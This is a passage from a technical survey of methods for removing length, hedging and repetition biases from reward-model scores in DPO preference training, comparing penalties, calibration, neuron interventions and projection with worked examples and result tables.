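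At the neutral λ, the share of reversed labels is arcsin(ρ) / π, where ρ is the original correlation. Dong and colleagues measured within-prompt correlations of 0.06 and 0.19 for two reward models, which give shares of about 2% and 6%, so removing a weak length bias should reverse very few labels. If the correlation is negative, as it was for one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the neutral λ is also negative, and the right correction would be a small bonus per token.

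Real data will differ from these figures because lengths are usually skewed, with a few very long answers, and because most pipelines pair the highest scorer with the lowest instead of pairing at random. Pairing this way makes the raw score gaps within pairs larger, so the penalty reverses fewer labels, but it can still replace one or both answers in a pair, as it did at λ = 0.003 above. Counting reversed labels would miss that change.

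### A penalty set by hand

Dong and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score, and a model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people would prefer. The second model was better at reasoning tasks, but they used the Bradley-Terry model, partly because ranking many candidates with it takes fewer computations and partly because subtracting a length penalty from a single score is easy. They set the penalty by hand at 0.001 points per character and compared the policy trained on the penalized scores with the one trained on unadjusted scores.

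| Measure | No penalty | 0.001 per character |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average answer length on Arena-Hard | 656 | 382 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 31.3 | 38.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 29.1 | 22.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| ARC (science questions) | 64.3 | 65.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 60.8 | 62.4 |

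The penalty made answers 42% shorter, but its effect on quality is less clear. The policy gained 6.8 points on AlpacaEval and lost 7.0 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical problems. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

Dong and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favours long answers, and suggest that the benchmark needs a length-controlled version. They point to a third policy, trained with UltraRM-13B as the scorer, which wrote the longest answers, averaging 745. It beat the penalised policy on Arena-Hard (24.3 against 22.1) despite a length-controlled win rate of only 20.7 on AlpacaEval. This suggests that the judge rewards length, but the same policy scored well below the unpenalised one, whose answers were shorter, so length can't explain everything. Technical problems may also need longer answers than the general requests in AlpacaEval. The length-controlled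 win rate is biased too, because it raises the figures of models that write briefly. The two benchmarks probably err in opposite directions, and the real change in quality lies somewhere between +6.8 and −7.0, a range too wide to show whether quality rose or fell.

The results on the other tests are inconclusive. Programming improved and maths got worse, each by less than 2 points. The programming gain amounts to three of HumanEval's 164 problems. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the paper gives two different scores for the unpenalised policy, 60.4 and 62.2, so it isn't clear whether the penalised policy's 60.4 is a decline. No test measured how well the policy expresses doubt. A length penalty may also make a policy overconfident, because it penalises caveats as well as padding.

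This penalty was probably much stronger than needed to remove the length bias. Suppose that, among candidates for the same prompt, scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point and lengths had a standard deviation of about 500 characters. With a correlation of 0.06, the neutral penalty would be 0.06 × 1/500, or 0.00012 per character, about an eighth of the penalty used. Both standard deviations are guesses, but they would have to be far off to account for the difference. A penalty above the neutral value may still be reasonable, because DPO tends to lengthen answers even when the pairs barely favor longer ones.

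When training is repeated, a λ that is too high makes the chosen answers shorter than the rejected ones in every round, so the policy's answers keep shrinking, just as they would keep growing without the penalty. The shrinking is somewhat self-limiting, because shorter answers tend to differ less in length, and so in penalty. A fixed λ should therefore have less influence as the policy's answers get shorter and more as they get longer. How quickly this happens will vary, so a developer who keeps λ constant would benefit from checking the average length of chosen and rejected answers in each round.

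### A penalty chosen from the pairs

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) try different penalty strengths and keep the one that brings the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. They call the method DICE.

DICE uses a policy already trained with DPO to score answers, so it needs no separate reward model. The score is β · log(π / π_ref), an expression from the derivation of DPO. It is high when the trained policy assigns an answer a higher probability than its reference model does. The researchers started with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the public data set UltraFeedback. They sampled 16 candidates per prompt, scored them this way, paired the best with the worst, and trained the policy on these pairs.

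These scores are particularly sensitive to length. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer has more terms that can raise the total. In the first set of pairs, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Subtracting a length penalty of λ|y| from a sum over tokens is the same as subtracting λ from each term, so an extra token raises the adjusted score only if it contributes more than λ.

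To choose λ, Chen and colleagues re-ranked the stored candidates at many values and computed the average length difference for each. The average changes in jumps as the pairs change, so they couldn't use methods that rely on derivatives, but an off-the-shelf search program found a good value quickly. At 0.023 points per character, the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. That λ is 23 times the value Dong and colleagues used, in the same unit. It subtracts 23 points per 1,000 characters, which would far outweigh an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, so the scores in DICE must be spread much more widely.

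They then trained one round of DPO with no penalty, with the chosen penalty and with twice that penalty. In a second set of runs, half of the training pairs came from UltraFeedback instead of the policy's own answers. Before this training, Zephyr had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%.

| Training pairs | Penalty per character | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
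|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All new | 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| All new | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| All new | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
| Half UltraFeedback | 0 | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| Half UltraFeedback | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
| Half UltraFeedback | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

Training on new pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by barely half a point without a penalty and by about 6 points with the chosen penalty. Doubling the penalty lost most of that gain and cut the average answer to 876 characters. With all-new pairs, it also lowered the raw win rate below Zephyr's starting point. The normal model roughly predicts this, since twice the neutral penalty should create a preference for short answers as strong as the original preference for long ones.

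These results are the best evidence here that the strength of the penalty matters as much as the penalty itself. But each row seems to be a single run, and the researchers tested no strengths between zero and 0.023, where the best value may well lie. They also used AlpacaEval results to choose β, though not to choose the penalty. The penalty didn't keep repeated training stable either. With the full method, the length-controlled win rate reached 20.7% after two rounds and dropped to 14.0% after the third, and a Llama-based model declined in the same way.

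For another scorer, the search favoured no penalty. When Chen and colleagues had the policy act as a judge and rate each answer from 0 to 5, the average length difference was closest to zero without a penalty, so they didn't apply one. Coarse ratings may explain this. Many of the 16 candidates will share the top or bottom rating, so even a tiny penalty makes the shortest top-rated answer the preferred one and the longest bottom-rated answer the rejected one. The penalty therefore can't adjust the length difference smoothly. The judge's pairs may still have had some length bias. After one round, the raw win rate had risen by 7.1 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 2.7, which is typical of a policy whose answers have grown longer.

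### What a zero difference assumes

Choosing a penalty that makes the average length difference zero assumes that good answers are, on average, no longer than bad ones. Suppose the score gap between two answers is their true difference in quality plus a bias of b points for every extra token. Suppose also that the quality of this policy's answers rises by q points per extra token on average. The score then rises by q + b points per token, and a penalty of q + b brings the average length difference to zero. A penalty of b would be enough to remove the bias, so the additional q points per token cancel a real difference in quality.

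In the normal example, the total was 0.004 points per token. If half of that reflected real quality, the right penalty would be 0.002. The adjusted scores would still have a correlation of 0.21 with length, and the chosen answers would still be longer on average, as they should be. Dividing the total into q and b requires evidence beyond the scores and lengths, such as the human judgements of padded answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected.

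Chen and colleagues justify zero by pointing to UltraFeedback, which they consider high-quality data and where length differences are spread almost evenly around zero. But UltraFeedback compares answers from many models. A strong model that writes concisely can offset a weak one that rambles, so the even spread is little evidence of whether one model's longer answers are better than its shorter ones.

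The starting model, Zephyr, also shows that balanced data doesn't guarantee a balanced result. It had learned its preferences from UltraFeedback, and its scores still favoured answers that were 1,031 characters longer.

The average difference can also be zero when the individual differences are large. This happens if the chosen answer is 500 characters longer in half the pairs and 500 characters shorter in the other half. That might be ideal, if the longer answers were chosen for essay requests and the shorter ones for simple questions, or it might be an accident of the scorer. The paper describes its goal as minimising the average absolute difference, but its formula takes the absolute value of the average, which is a looser condition because opposite differences cancel.

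### A retest that changed little

A year later, the penalty did much worse in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a baseline for a new method. That method infers what sort of answer each prompt calls for and describes it in the system prompt. The researchers first trained the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with DPO on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then trained it for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, with two answers per prompt. PairRM, a small model that ranks answers by comparing them, scored the answers.

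| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 13.1% | 1,709 | 6.53 |
| Length penalty | 12.2% | 1,689 | 6.60 |
| Length term in the DPO loss | 13.1% | 1,613 | 6.80 |
| Their own method | 15.2% | 1,187 | 6.88 |

The penalty shortened answers by 20 characters, or about 1%, and the length-controlled win rate fell by 0.9 points. The score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 0 to 10, rose slightly. Kim and colleagues conclude that simple length control is often unstable and doesn't work well.

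The way they chose the penalty's strength casts doubt on this. They ran one round with each of three values and kept the one that gave the shortest answers. After that round, answers averaged 1,418 characters without a penalty, and 1,414, 1,406 and 1,433 with penalties of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 per character. If the penalty had determined many labels, answers should have become steadily shorter as it increased, but the strongest penalty gave the longest answers. These differences look like noise, and the value they kept, 0.001, also had the lowest length-controlled win rate of the three.

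It isn't clear why the penalty had so little effect. PairRM's scores may be spread so widely that even a penalty of 0.01 per character rarely changes which answer wins. With only two answers per prompt, the penalty can only swap the labels, whereas in the five-candidate example it found two other answers that made a better pair. One round of training on 5,000 pairs also barely changed the length of answers in any of the runs, so it was a poor test for choosing the penalty's strength. Computing the average length difference of the pairs, as Chen and colleagues did, would have shown before any training whether a given λ had any effect.

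The 0.9-point fall in performance is also smaller than the variation between runs of another baseline. When Kim and colleagues repeated that baseline with three random seeds, its length-controlled win rate ranged from 12.6% to 14.2%. They didn't report repeated runs for the penalty. Their own method's short answers may partly reflect its starting point, a policy that had learned to use system prompts and already averaged only 1,135 characters, compared with 1,409 for the policy behind the other baselines. The method still controlled length better, with answers growing by 5% over four rounds, compared with 21% for the uncorrected policy.

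The experiment is weak evidence that length penalties harm quality, and better evidence that a value of λ doesn't transfer between setups. A penalty of 0.001 per character shortened answers by 42% for Dong and colleagues, but it had almost no effect in this experiment, which used a different scorer, policy and number of candidates.

### Putting length into the training loss

Developers can leave the labels alone and correct for length during training. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* introduced the usual version, and *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* applies a length term in each round of a repeated pipeline. If m stands for the difference inside the ordinary DPO loss, the new loss for a pair is

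Loss = −log σ( m + α(|chosen| − |rejected|) )

where α plays the same role as λ. The term follows from the same goal as the score penalty. Repeating the derivation of DPO with r − α|y| in place of r adds exactly this length difference to the loss.

The loss term changes how much a pair influences training, but unlike a score penalty, it can't reverse the pair's label. The size of a DPO training step is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is zero. For C over E, with a length difference of 330 tokens and α = 0.003, the term adds 0.99 to m, and σ(−m) falls to 0.27. For a pair whose chosen answer is 120 tokens shorter, σ(−m) rises to 0.59. At α = 0.02, the value for C over E falls to about 0.001, so the pair has almost no influence at first. A score penalty of the same size would have made C the rejected answer. The loss term also can't make B the chosen answer,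 because B was never in the pair.

Two direct comparisons of the methods had opposite results. Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr on unadjusted pairs with the length term in the loss, at the two strengths its inventors had suggested. The length-controlled win rate was 16.3% at an average length of 2,629 characters with one strength, and 16.0% at 2,030 characters with the other. Their score penalty reached 18.9% at 2,109 characters. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the loss term did better, cutting length by 6% with almost no change in the length-controlled win rate. In both cases, the method that did worse may just have had the wrong strength. The score penalty is easier to tune because developers can check its effect on the pairs before training, while each new value of α in the loss term needs a training run.

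Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, use another change to the loss in a 1-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Ordinary DPO adds up log(π / π_ref) over all the tokens of an answer. If training raises each token's term by 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens gains 1 point and an answer of 400 tokens gains 4, so the loss depends on length even when the change per token is identical. Length-normalised DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens:

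m = β · ( average of log(π / π_ref) over the chosen answer − the same average over the rejected answer )

Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. Prignano and colleagues use β = 5, while Kim and colleagues used 0.01 with PairRM. Averaging matters more for a reasoning model than for a chatbot, because a reasoning model's worked solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Training consisted of 140 updates with 128 pairs each. It took place between distillation from a larger model and several runs of reinforcement learning, so the finished model's maths results can't be credited to this step.

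According to Prignano and colleagues, the averaging in length-normalised DPO stops the preference signal from favouring either shorter or longer answers. This is true of how the loss is calculated, but averaging doesn't correct the preference labels. In their pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solutions and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, so the labels didn't come from a reward model. If a biased reward model had made the pairs, and the chosen answers contained more padding than the rejected ones, length-normalised DPO would still raise the per-token probability of padding.

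## Estimating a bias and removing it from the score

Developers can use a reward model's scores to estimate how much the model adds for extra length, then subtract that amount. They don't have to guess the strength of the correction, as they would with a length penalty set by hand, and the correction adapts to the scale of each model's scores.

### Fitting a straight line

The simplest estimate comes from linear regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts score from length:

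predicted score = a + s · length

The slope s is the number of points associated with each extra token, about 0.0035 for the five candidates. The prediction is the typical score for an answer of that length. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score leaves the residual, which becomes the adjusted score.

| Candidate | Length (tokens) | Score | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
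| A | 100 | 2.0 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| B | 180 | 2.3 | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 420 | 2.9 | 2.48 | 0.42 |
| D | 300 | 1.1 | 2.07 | −0.97 |
| E | 90 | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.73 |

B becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one, the same pair that a penalty of 0.003 produced. The results match because both methods penalize length. The constant a is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison and leaves a length penalty whose strength, λ = s, comes from the regression.

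Five answers are far too few for this choice. The standard error of the slope is 0.0032, almost as large as the slope. Without C, the slope would be −0.00025, and the correction would very slightly favour long answers. C is the longest answer and has the highest score, so the correction penalises C for a bias estimate that largely comes from C itself. A stable estimate needs many more answers, but most pipelines sample only a handful per prompt, so developers have to combine answers from different prompts.

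### One slope for many prompts

Suppose one prompt asks for a definition and gets answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens that score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Another asks for an essay and gets answers of 450, 500 and 550 tokens that score 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.002 points per token. But a line fitted to all six answers has a slope of 0.0049, mostly because of the 2-point difference between the prompts. With a Bradley-Terry scorer, that difference may be just an arbitrary constant.

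If a developer uses the pooled slope to correct the scores, the longest answer to each prompt goes from scoring 0.2 points above the shortest to scoring 0.29 below it. Both labels reverse, and the new preference for short answers is stronger than the old preference for long ones. Yet the pooled correlation between length and adjusted score is exactly zero. Linear regression always produces this result on the data it was fitted to, so the developer can't use the pooled correlation to check whether the correction worked.

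For a straight line, the solution is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length from the scores and lengths of its answers, then fit one line through all the differences. In the example, this gives the correct slope of 0.002. Lamparth recommends centring corrections in this way. The same slope still applies to definitions and essays, but it no longer depends on differences between prompts.

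### From a line to a curve

A straight line also assumes that every extra token is worth the same, whereas a reward model may give a lot of credit for a second paragraph and almost none for a tenth. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, therefore estimate a curve. They treat the score as a sum of two parts:

score = quality + bias(length)

The method relies on three assumptions. The first is that quality doesn't depend on length, so answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. The second is that the bias changes gradually, so answers of similar length have a similar bias. The third is that the data contain enough answers near every length. If all three hold and answers of 1,600 characters have a higher average score than answers of 400 characters, the difference is due to the bias.

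The simplest version estimates the bias at a given length as the average score of all answers within a fixed distance of that length. A wide window blurs real changes in the bias, while a narrow one may contain too few answers. The main version uses local regression (LOESS or LOWESS). To estimate the bias at 400 characters, it fits a straight line to a set fraction of the answers, those closest to 400 characters, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The line's value at 400 is the estimate. Repeating this across the whole range of lengths produces a curve. The method then fits the curve again with less weight on answers far from it, so that a few extreme scores don't distort the result.

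Suppose the curve has these heights:

| Length (characters) | Typical score |
|---:|---:|
| 200 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1.5 |
| 800 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 | 2.1 |

An answer of 1,600 characters scores 2.2 and one of 400 characters scores 1.8. The curve predicts a 0.6-point gap from length alone, so after correction the shorter answer leads by 0.2. A straight line from the curve's first point to its last would have predicted a gap of 1.4 points.

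Calibrating 300,000 scored answers took 30 seconds on one processor, and Huang and colleagues report that a few hundred answers are enough for a usable curve. The weaker a reward model's correlation with length, the fewer labels the method changed, so it changed few labels for models that were already fairly unbiased. A fixed penalty followed this pattern much less consistently.

The method can also correct the judgments of a general-purpose language model that compares two answers. Huang and colleagues converted GPT-4's preference probabilities into score gaps by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula, then estimated how those gaps depended on the difference in length. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between GPT-4's ranking of models and that of an early 2024 version of Chatbot Arena from 0.927 to 0.974, about the same as the length-controlled win rate achieved.

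FiMi-RM, a 2025 method, also learns a non-linear length curve, but it fits the curve with a small additional model and then trains the reward model further to incorporate the result. Post-hoc calibration needs only the stored scores. Neither method's curve can separate bias from quality by itself.

### Benchmark gains and trained policies

Huang and colleagues tested their method on RewardBench with 33 Bradley-Terry reward models. They report an average gain of 3.11 points from first applying a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character and then calibrating the result. Calibration alone lowered the accuracy of five models, by about a point at most.

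In theory, the penalty in this combination should make no difference. Local regression fits straight lines, so a linear penalty lowers the curve by exactly as much as it lowers each score, and subtracting the curve cancels it. The RewardBench results fit this: the remaining correlation with length averaged 0.0229 in absolute value with the penalty and 0.0233 without it, compared with 0.293 for the original scores. On AlpacaEval, however, the two versions gave very different results for most reward models, and the description of the method doesn't explain why.

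The experiment closest to ordinary preference training used 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts with five answers each. Huang and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and ran DPO on two policies. The reward models were FsfairX and GRM, an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives length-controlled win rates and, in brackets, the average answer length in characters.

| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Calibrated scores |
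|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

Calibration improved the win rate by 7 to 10 points over the original scores. A fixed penalty achieved most of that gain in three of the four cases. The Gemma results are the best argument for calibration. Those policies did better with calibration than with the penalty, and their answers were about 300 characters longer, so the improvement didn't come simply from shortening answers more.

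DPO also lowered the policies' average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Calibration reduced this drop by 1 to 3 points but didn't eliminate it. Huang and colleagues don't give raw win rates for these policies, so we can't tell whether the judge picked their answers more often before the adjustment for length.

### When quality depends on length

The assumption that quality doesn't depend on length is often wrong. Suppose a reward model is perfectly accurate, and many of the answers under 100 characters are refusals or stop in mid-sentence. The short answers average −2 points, and answers of 1,000 characters average 1 point. Calibration treats the 3-point difference as bias and removes it. A typical broken answer then ties with a typical complete one, and a slightly better broken answer can be chosen over the complete one.

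Fitting a curve can remove more of the real differences in quality than fitting a straight line, because a curve can match more complex relationships between length and quality. If the best answers to a set of prompts tend to be of medium length, with short ones incomplete and long ones rambling, a straight line will be nearly flat and correct little. A curve will rise in the middle, so subtracting it will lower the scores of the best answers.

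Huang and colleagues suggest multiplying the curve by a constant, so developers can remove only part of the effect. As with a length penalty, developers need evidence beyond the scores and lengths to choose the right constant.

Shinoda and colleagues found signs of overcorrection when they tested the calibration on RM-Bench, which combines correct and incorrect answers with plain and elaborate styles. In Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in Hard comparisons, the incorrect answer does. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both.

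| FsfairX scores | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibrated | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration replaced a 39-point gap in favour of elaborate answers with a 20-point gap in favour of plain ones. Overall accuracy didn't change, so neither the old bias nor the new one would have been visible from that figure alone. On RewardBench, the same calibration raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. A shift towards short answers can raise accuracy on a benchmark if enough of its better answers are short, so an improvement there doesn't show that the correction is the right size.

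The calibration worked better for a 2-billion-parameter version of GRM. Its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 69.5% on Easy and rose from 45.7% to 67.0% on Hard, which nearly balanced the two. Overall accuracy rose by about a point.

### What happens within each prompt

Huang and colleagues fit one curve to answers from all prompts, so their method can have the same error as the pooled line. Lamparth re-tested the method on five reward models with best-of-N selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt and picks the one with the highest score.

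On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the pooled correlation between length and score almost to zero, but it left all four of the newer reward models with negative correlations within prompts. Three of these correlations were larger in magnitude than before calibration. The calibration had made these models score shorter answers higher, as in the example with the definition and the essay.

On GSM8K, the school maths problems, the error went the other way. After calibration, all five reward models favoured longer solutions over shorter ones to the same problem, and for the four newer models the correlation between length and score was larger than before. One possible reason is that harder problems need longer solutions and also produce more mistakes. Long solutions would then score lower across the whole data set, and the calibration would compensate by giving every long solution extra points,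 even when shorter solutions to the same problem were just as good.

The effects on best-of-N were mixed. Selecting AlpacaEval answers by calibrated score lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. So the calibration does harm only in some cases, and the near-zero pooled correlation did not indicate which cases. Lamparth also helped develop a competing correction, the projection by Fein and colleagues, so an independent test is useful.

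Shinoda and colleagues measured how calibration changes preference pairs. With FsfairX, the chosen answer was the longer one in 63.2% of pairs before calibration and only 41.7% after, so training on the pairs now pushed the policy toward shorter answers. With the small GRM, the share fell only from 54.9% to 52.7%. They then trained policies on the pairs, using the same candidates as Huang and colleagues. Each table cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate.

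| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, small GRM | 37.5% / 47.5% | 44.5% / 40.2% | 39.8% / 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8% / 49.7% | 44.0% / 46.9% | 43.1% / 47.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, small GRM | 58.8% / 57.2% | 61.5% / 50.0% | 59.9% / 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3% / 58.6% | 61.0% / 54.6% | 60.6% / 51.3% |

Calibration again raised the length-controlled win rate every time, but by 1 to 5 points instead of 7 to 10. The fixed penalty raised it more in all four cases, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. Raw win rates fell in three of the four cases with calibration and in all four with the penalty. The judge's bias toward long answers probably explains some of that fall. But the Gemma policy trained on calibrated FsfairX scores lost 7 points of raw win rate, and its answers averaged 1,522 characters,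 barely longer than before DPO. For this pair of models, calibration may well have removed useful content along with the padding.

### Holding neurons at a typical value

Length is easy to count, but the reward model may respond to something else that tends to accompany length. Some researchers therefore look for the bias inside the model. Shinoda and colleagues look for it in neurons, the individual numbers that the network computes to produce a score.

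They use 500 comparisons from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly, positively or negatively, with each of five traits: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over the 500 comparisons and run the rest of the network as usual.

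The reasoning comes from causal analysis. An answer can affect the score through its content or through neurons that track its style. If those neurons have the same value for both answers, any remaining difference in score must come from something else. For the two answers about autumn leaves, the intervention lowered the wrong answer's score to −3.1250 and the correct answer's to −3.0625, so the correct answer now scores higher.

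This argument depends on the neurons tracking only style. A neuron that is more active for long answers may also respond to how much information they contain. If so, holding its value constant makes the model somewhat worse at judging content. Shinoda and colleagues limit this risk by choosing the number of neurons that works best on the 500 comparisons. They selected 21,500 neurons in the small GRM (1.7% of the total) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (less than 0.1%).

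With so few neurons changed, FsfairX's length bias stayed almost the same. The chosen answer was the longer one in 63.4% of pairs, compared with 63.2% before, and accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench fell slightly. The intervention had more effect on the small GRM, where the share of pairs with a longer chosen answer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%.

The trained policies' length-controlled win rates still rose in all four cases, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and their raw win rates rose in three. This is a better balance than the penalty or the calibration achieved. But for FsfairX the gains can't have come from a weaker length bias in the pairs, and they may be partly noise. When Shinoda and colleagues left out the neurons for exclamation marks, about 100 of the 1,900, the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate dropped from 39.5% to 37.1%, below the 37.8% it reached with no intervention. So few neurons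 seem unlikely to account for the whole gain, so differences of about 2 points between these runs probably mean little.

Shinoda and colleagues also note that policies trained with the small corrected reward models were about as good as those trained with INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters. The correction explains only part of this result, because with the Llama policy, FsfairX matched INF-ORM's raw win rate without any correction (49.7% against 49.6%).

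### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues remove a pattern spread across many neurons. Just before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, h. They collect h for verbose correct solutions to maths problems and for concise correct solutions to the same problems, then subtract one average from the other:

p = average h of verbose answers − average h of concise answers, rescaled to length 1

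The result is a direction in the model's internal space along which verbose answers differ from concise ones. The product p · h measures how far a given answer lies in that direction. To correct a score, they remove this component before the final layer:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

Setting α = 1, as they do for length, removes the component completely. To correct several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular, which avoids removing any overlap twice.

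The final layer of a reward model is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If w stands for the weights, the correction amounts to

adjusted score = score − α (w · p)(p · h)

This correction has the same form as a length penalty, with the model's internal measure of verbosity, p · h, in place of the token count and w · p in place of λ. Suppose w · p is 0.5 and two answers have verbosity readings of 4 and 1. The first answer loses 2 points and the second loses 0.5, so the first drops 1.5 points relative to the second.

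The reward model's own weights determine both the strength and the sign of the correction. If a model penalises verbose answers, w · p is negative and the correction raises their scores. The newer reward models penalised verbose maths solutions, while DeBERTa favoured them, so a developer using an ordinary penalty would first have to find out the direction of the model's bias.

The method also avoids the issue with pooled prompts, since it pairs each verbose solution with a concise one for the same problem. Both solutions are correct, so the direction should contain little information about correctness, but it may contain other differences between them, such as clarity. If the rewriting made the verbose versions confusing as well as long, the correction would also make the reward model less sensitive to confusion. Developers also need access to the reward model's internal state, which rules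 out most commercial language models used as judges.

In the maths test, the projection significantly reduced the gap between concise and verbose solutions for both the newer models and DeBERTa, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. But removing a bias doesn't make a model better at judging. DeBERTa did no better than chance when lengths were similar, so its high success rate with verbose solutions should fall towards chance as the bias disappears. Fein and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2, and say that the directions they found still reduced bias on other kinds of data.

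Lamparth's best-of-N tests also included the projection. Selecting with the corrected scores improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth. The projection did better than the calibration, though this result comes from researchers who worked on the projection method.

Fein and colleagues built the hedging direction from pairs such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris" and "The answer is Paris". Removing it made all five reward models more likely to score a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one. It also made them more likely to score a hedged answer above a plain one when both were wrong.

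After the correction, all five reward models still scored the direct version higher when they could already identify the correct answer without hedging, and scored the hedged version higher when they had ranked the answers wrongly. This suggests that the models had some information about their own uncertainty, which a general penalty on the hedging phrase had hidden. Preference pairs built from such scores could train a policy to express doubt on difficult questions and answer easy ones plainly.

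The main test reused the phrase that the direction was built from, so it is unclear how well the correction would work for doubts expressed in other words. A single direction can also capture only a fairly simple trait, and Fein and colleagues found sycophancy hard to correct this way.

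## Repetition and broken output

Repetition and broken output are much easier to detect than padding or flattery. A response that repeats the same sentence 200 times is bad whatever the question was, and a short program can usually catch it without access to the reward model.

Looping is a particular problem for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school maths contest. All of them looped to some extent under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token. One model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model it had learned from barely looped. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

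### Counting repeats

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The usual measure of repetition is the share of n-grams that have already appeared in the same answer:

repeat share = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

The text "a b c a b c a b c" has nine words and seven three-word sequences. Three of these are distinct ("a b c", "b c a" and "c a b"), so the other four, or 57%, are repeats.

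Measuring the share of repeated n-grams works well for short answers but can miss a loop at the end of a long one. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of sound reasoning and then loops for 500, only about 20% of the n-grams are repeats. To reach a threshold of 50%, the loop has to run about as long as everything before it.

Loop tests instead detect a single passage that recurs many times. Pipis and colleagues count an answer as looping if any 30-gram appears at least 20 times, or 10 times for ordinary chat models, whose answers are shorter. At the threshold of 20, an answer that repeats a 15-token sentence would count as looping after 315 tokens, but one that repeats a 200-token paragraph would count only after 3,830. The researchers call the test fairly strict and found similar trends with other settings.

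Neither method detects a model that repeats itself in different words. In one example from Pipis and colleagues, a model keeps slightly rewording the same point about alphabetical order well before it gets stuck on identical text.

### Three ways to treat a looping answer

Developers can lower a repetitive answer's score, with a larger penalty for more repetition, or discard the answer before building the pair. They can also allow it only as the rejected answer.

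In the earlier example, C had the highest score of the five candidates, at 2.9. Suppose C ends in a loop and 60% of its n-grams are repeats, while the other candidates have no repeated n-grams.

| Treatment of C | Preference pair |
|---|---|
| None | C over E |
| Subtract 2 points × repeat share | B over E |
| Subtract 5 points × repeat share | B over C |
| Discard | B over E |
| Bar from chosen; reject the lowest scorer | B over E |
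| Bar from chosen; always reject a loop | B over C |

All the treatments stop DPO from training the policy towards C, but discarding C also removes a training signal against it. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, so the policy can fit B over E perfectly and still be as likely to write C as before. To fit B over C, it has to make C less likely relative to B.

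Barring C from being chosen doesn't guarantee that the policy learns directly from the loop either. E scores lower than C, so a rule that rejects the lowest scorer still rejects E. C enters the pair only if the rule forces it in or a penalty is large enough to put it last.

### Fewer loops in document transcription

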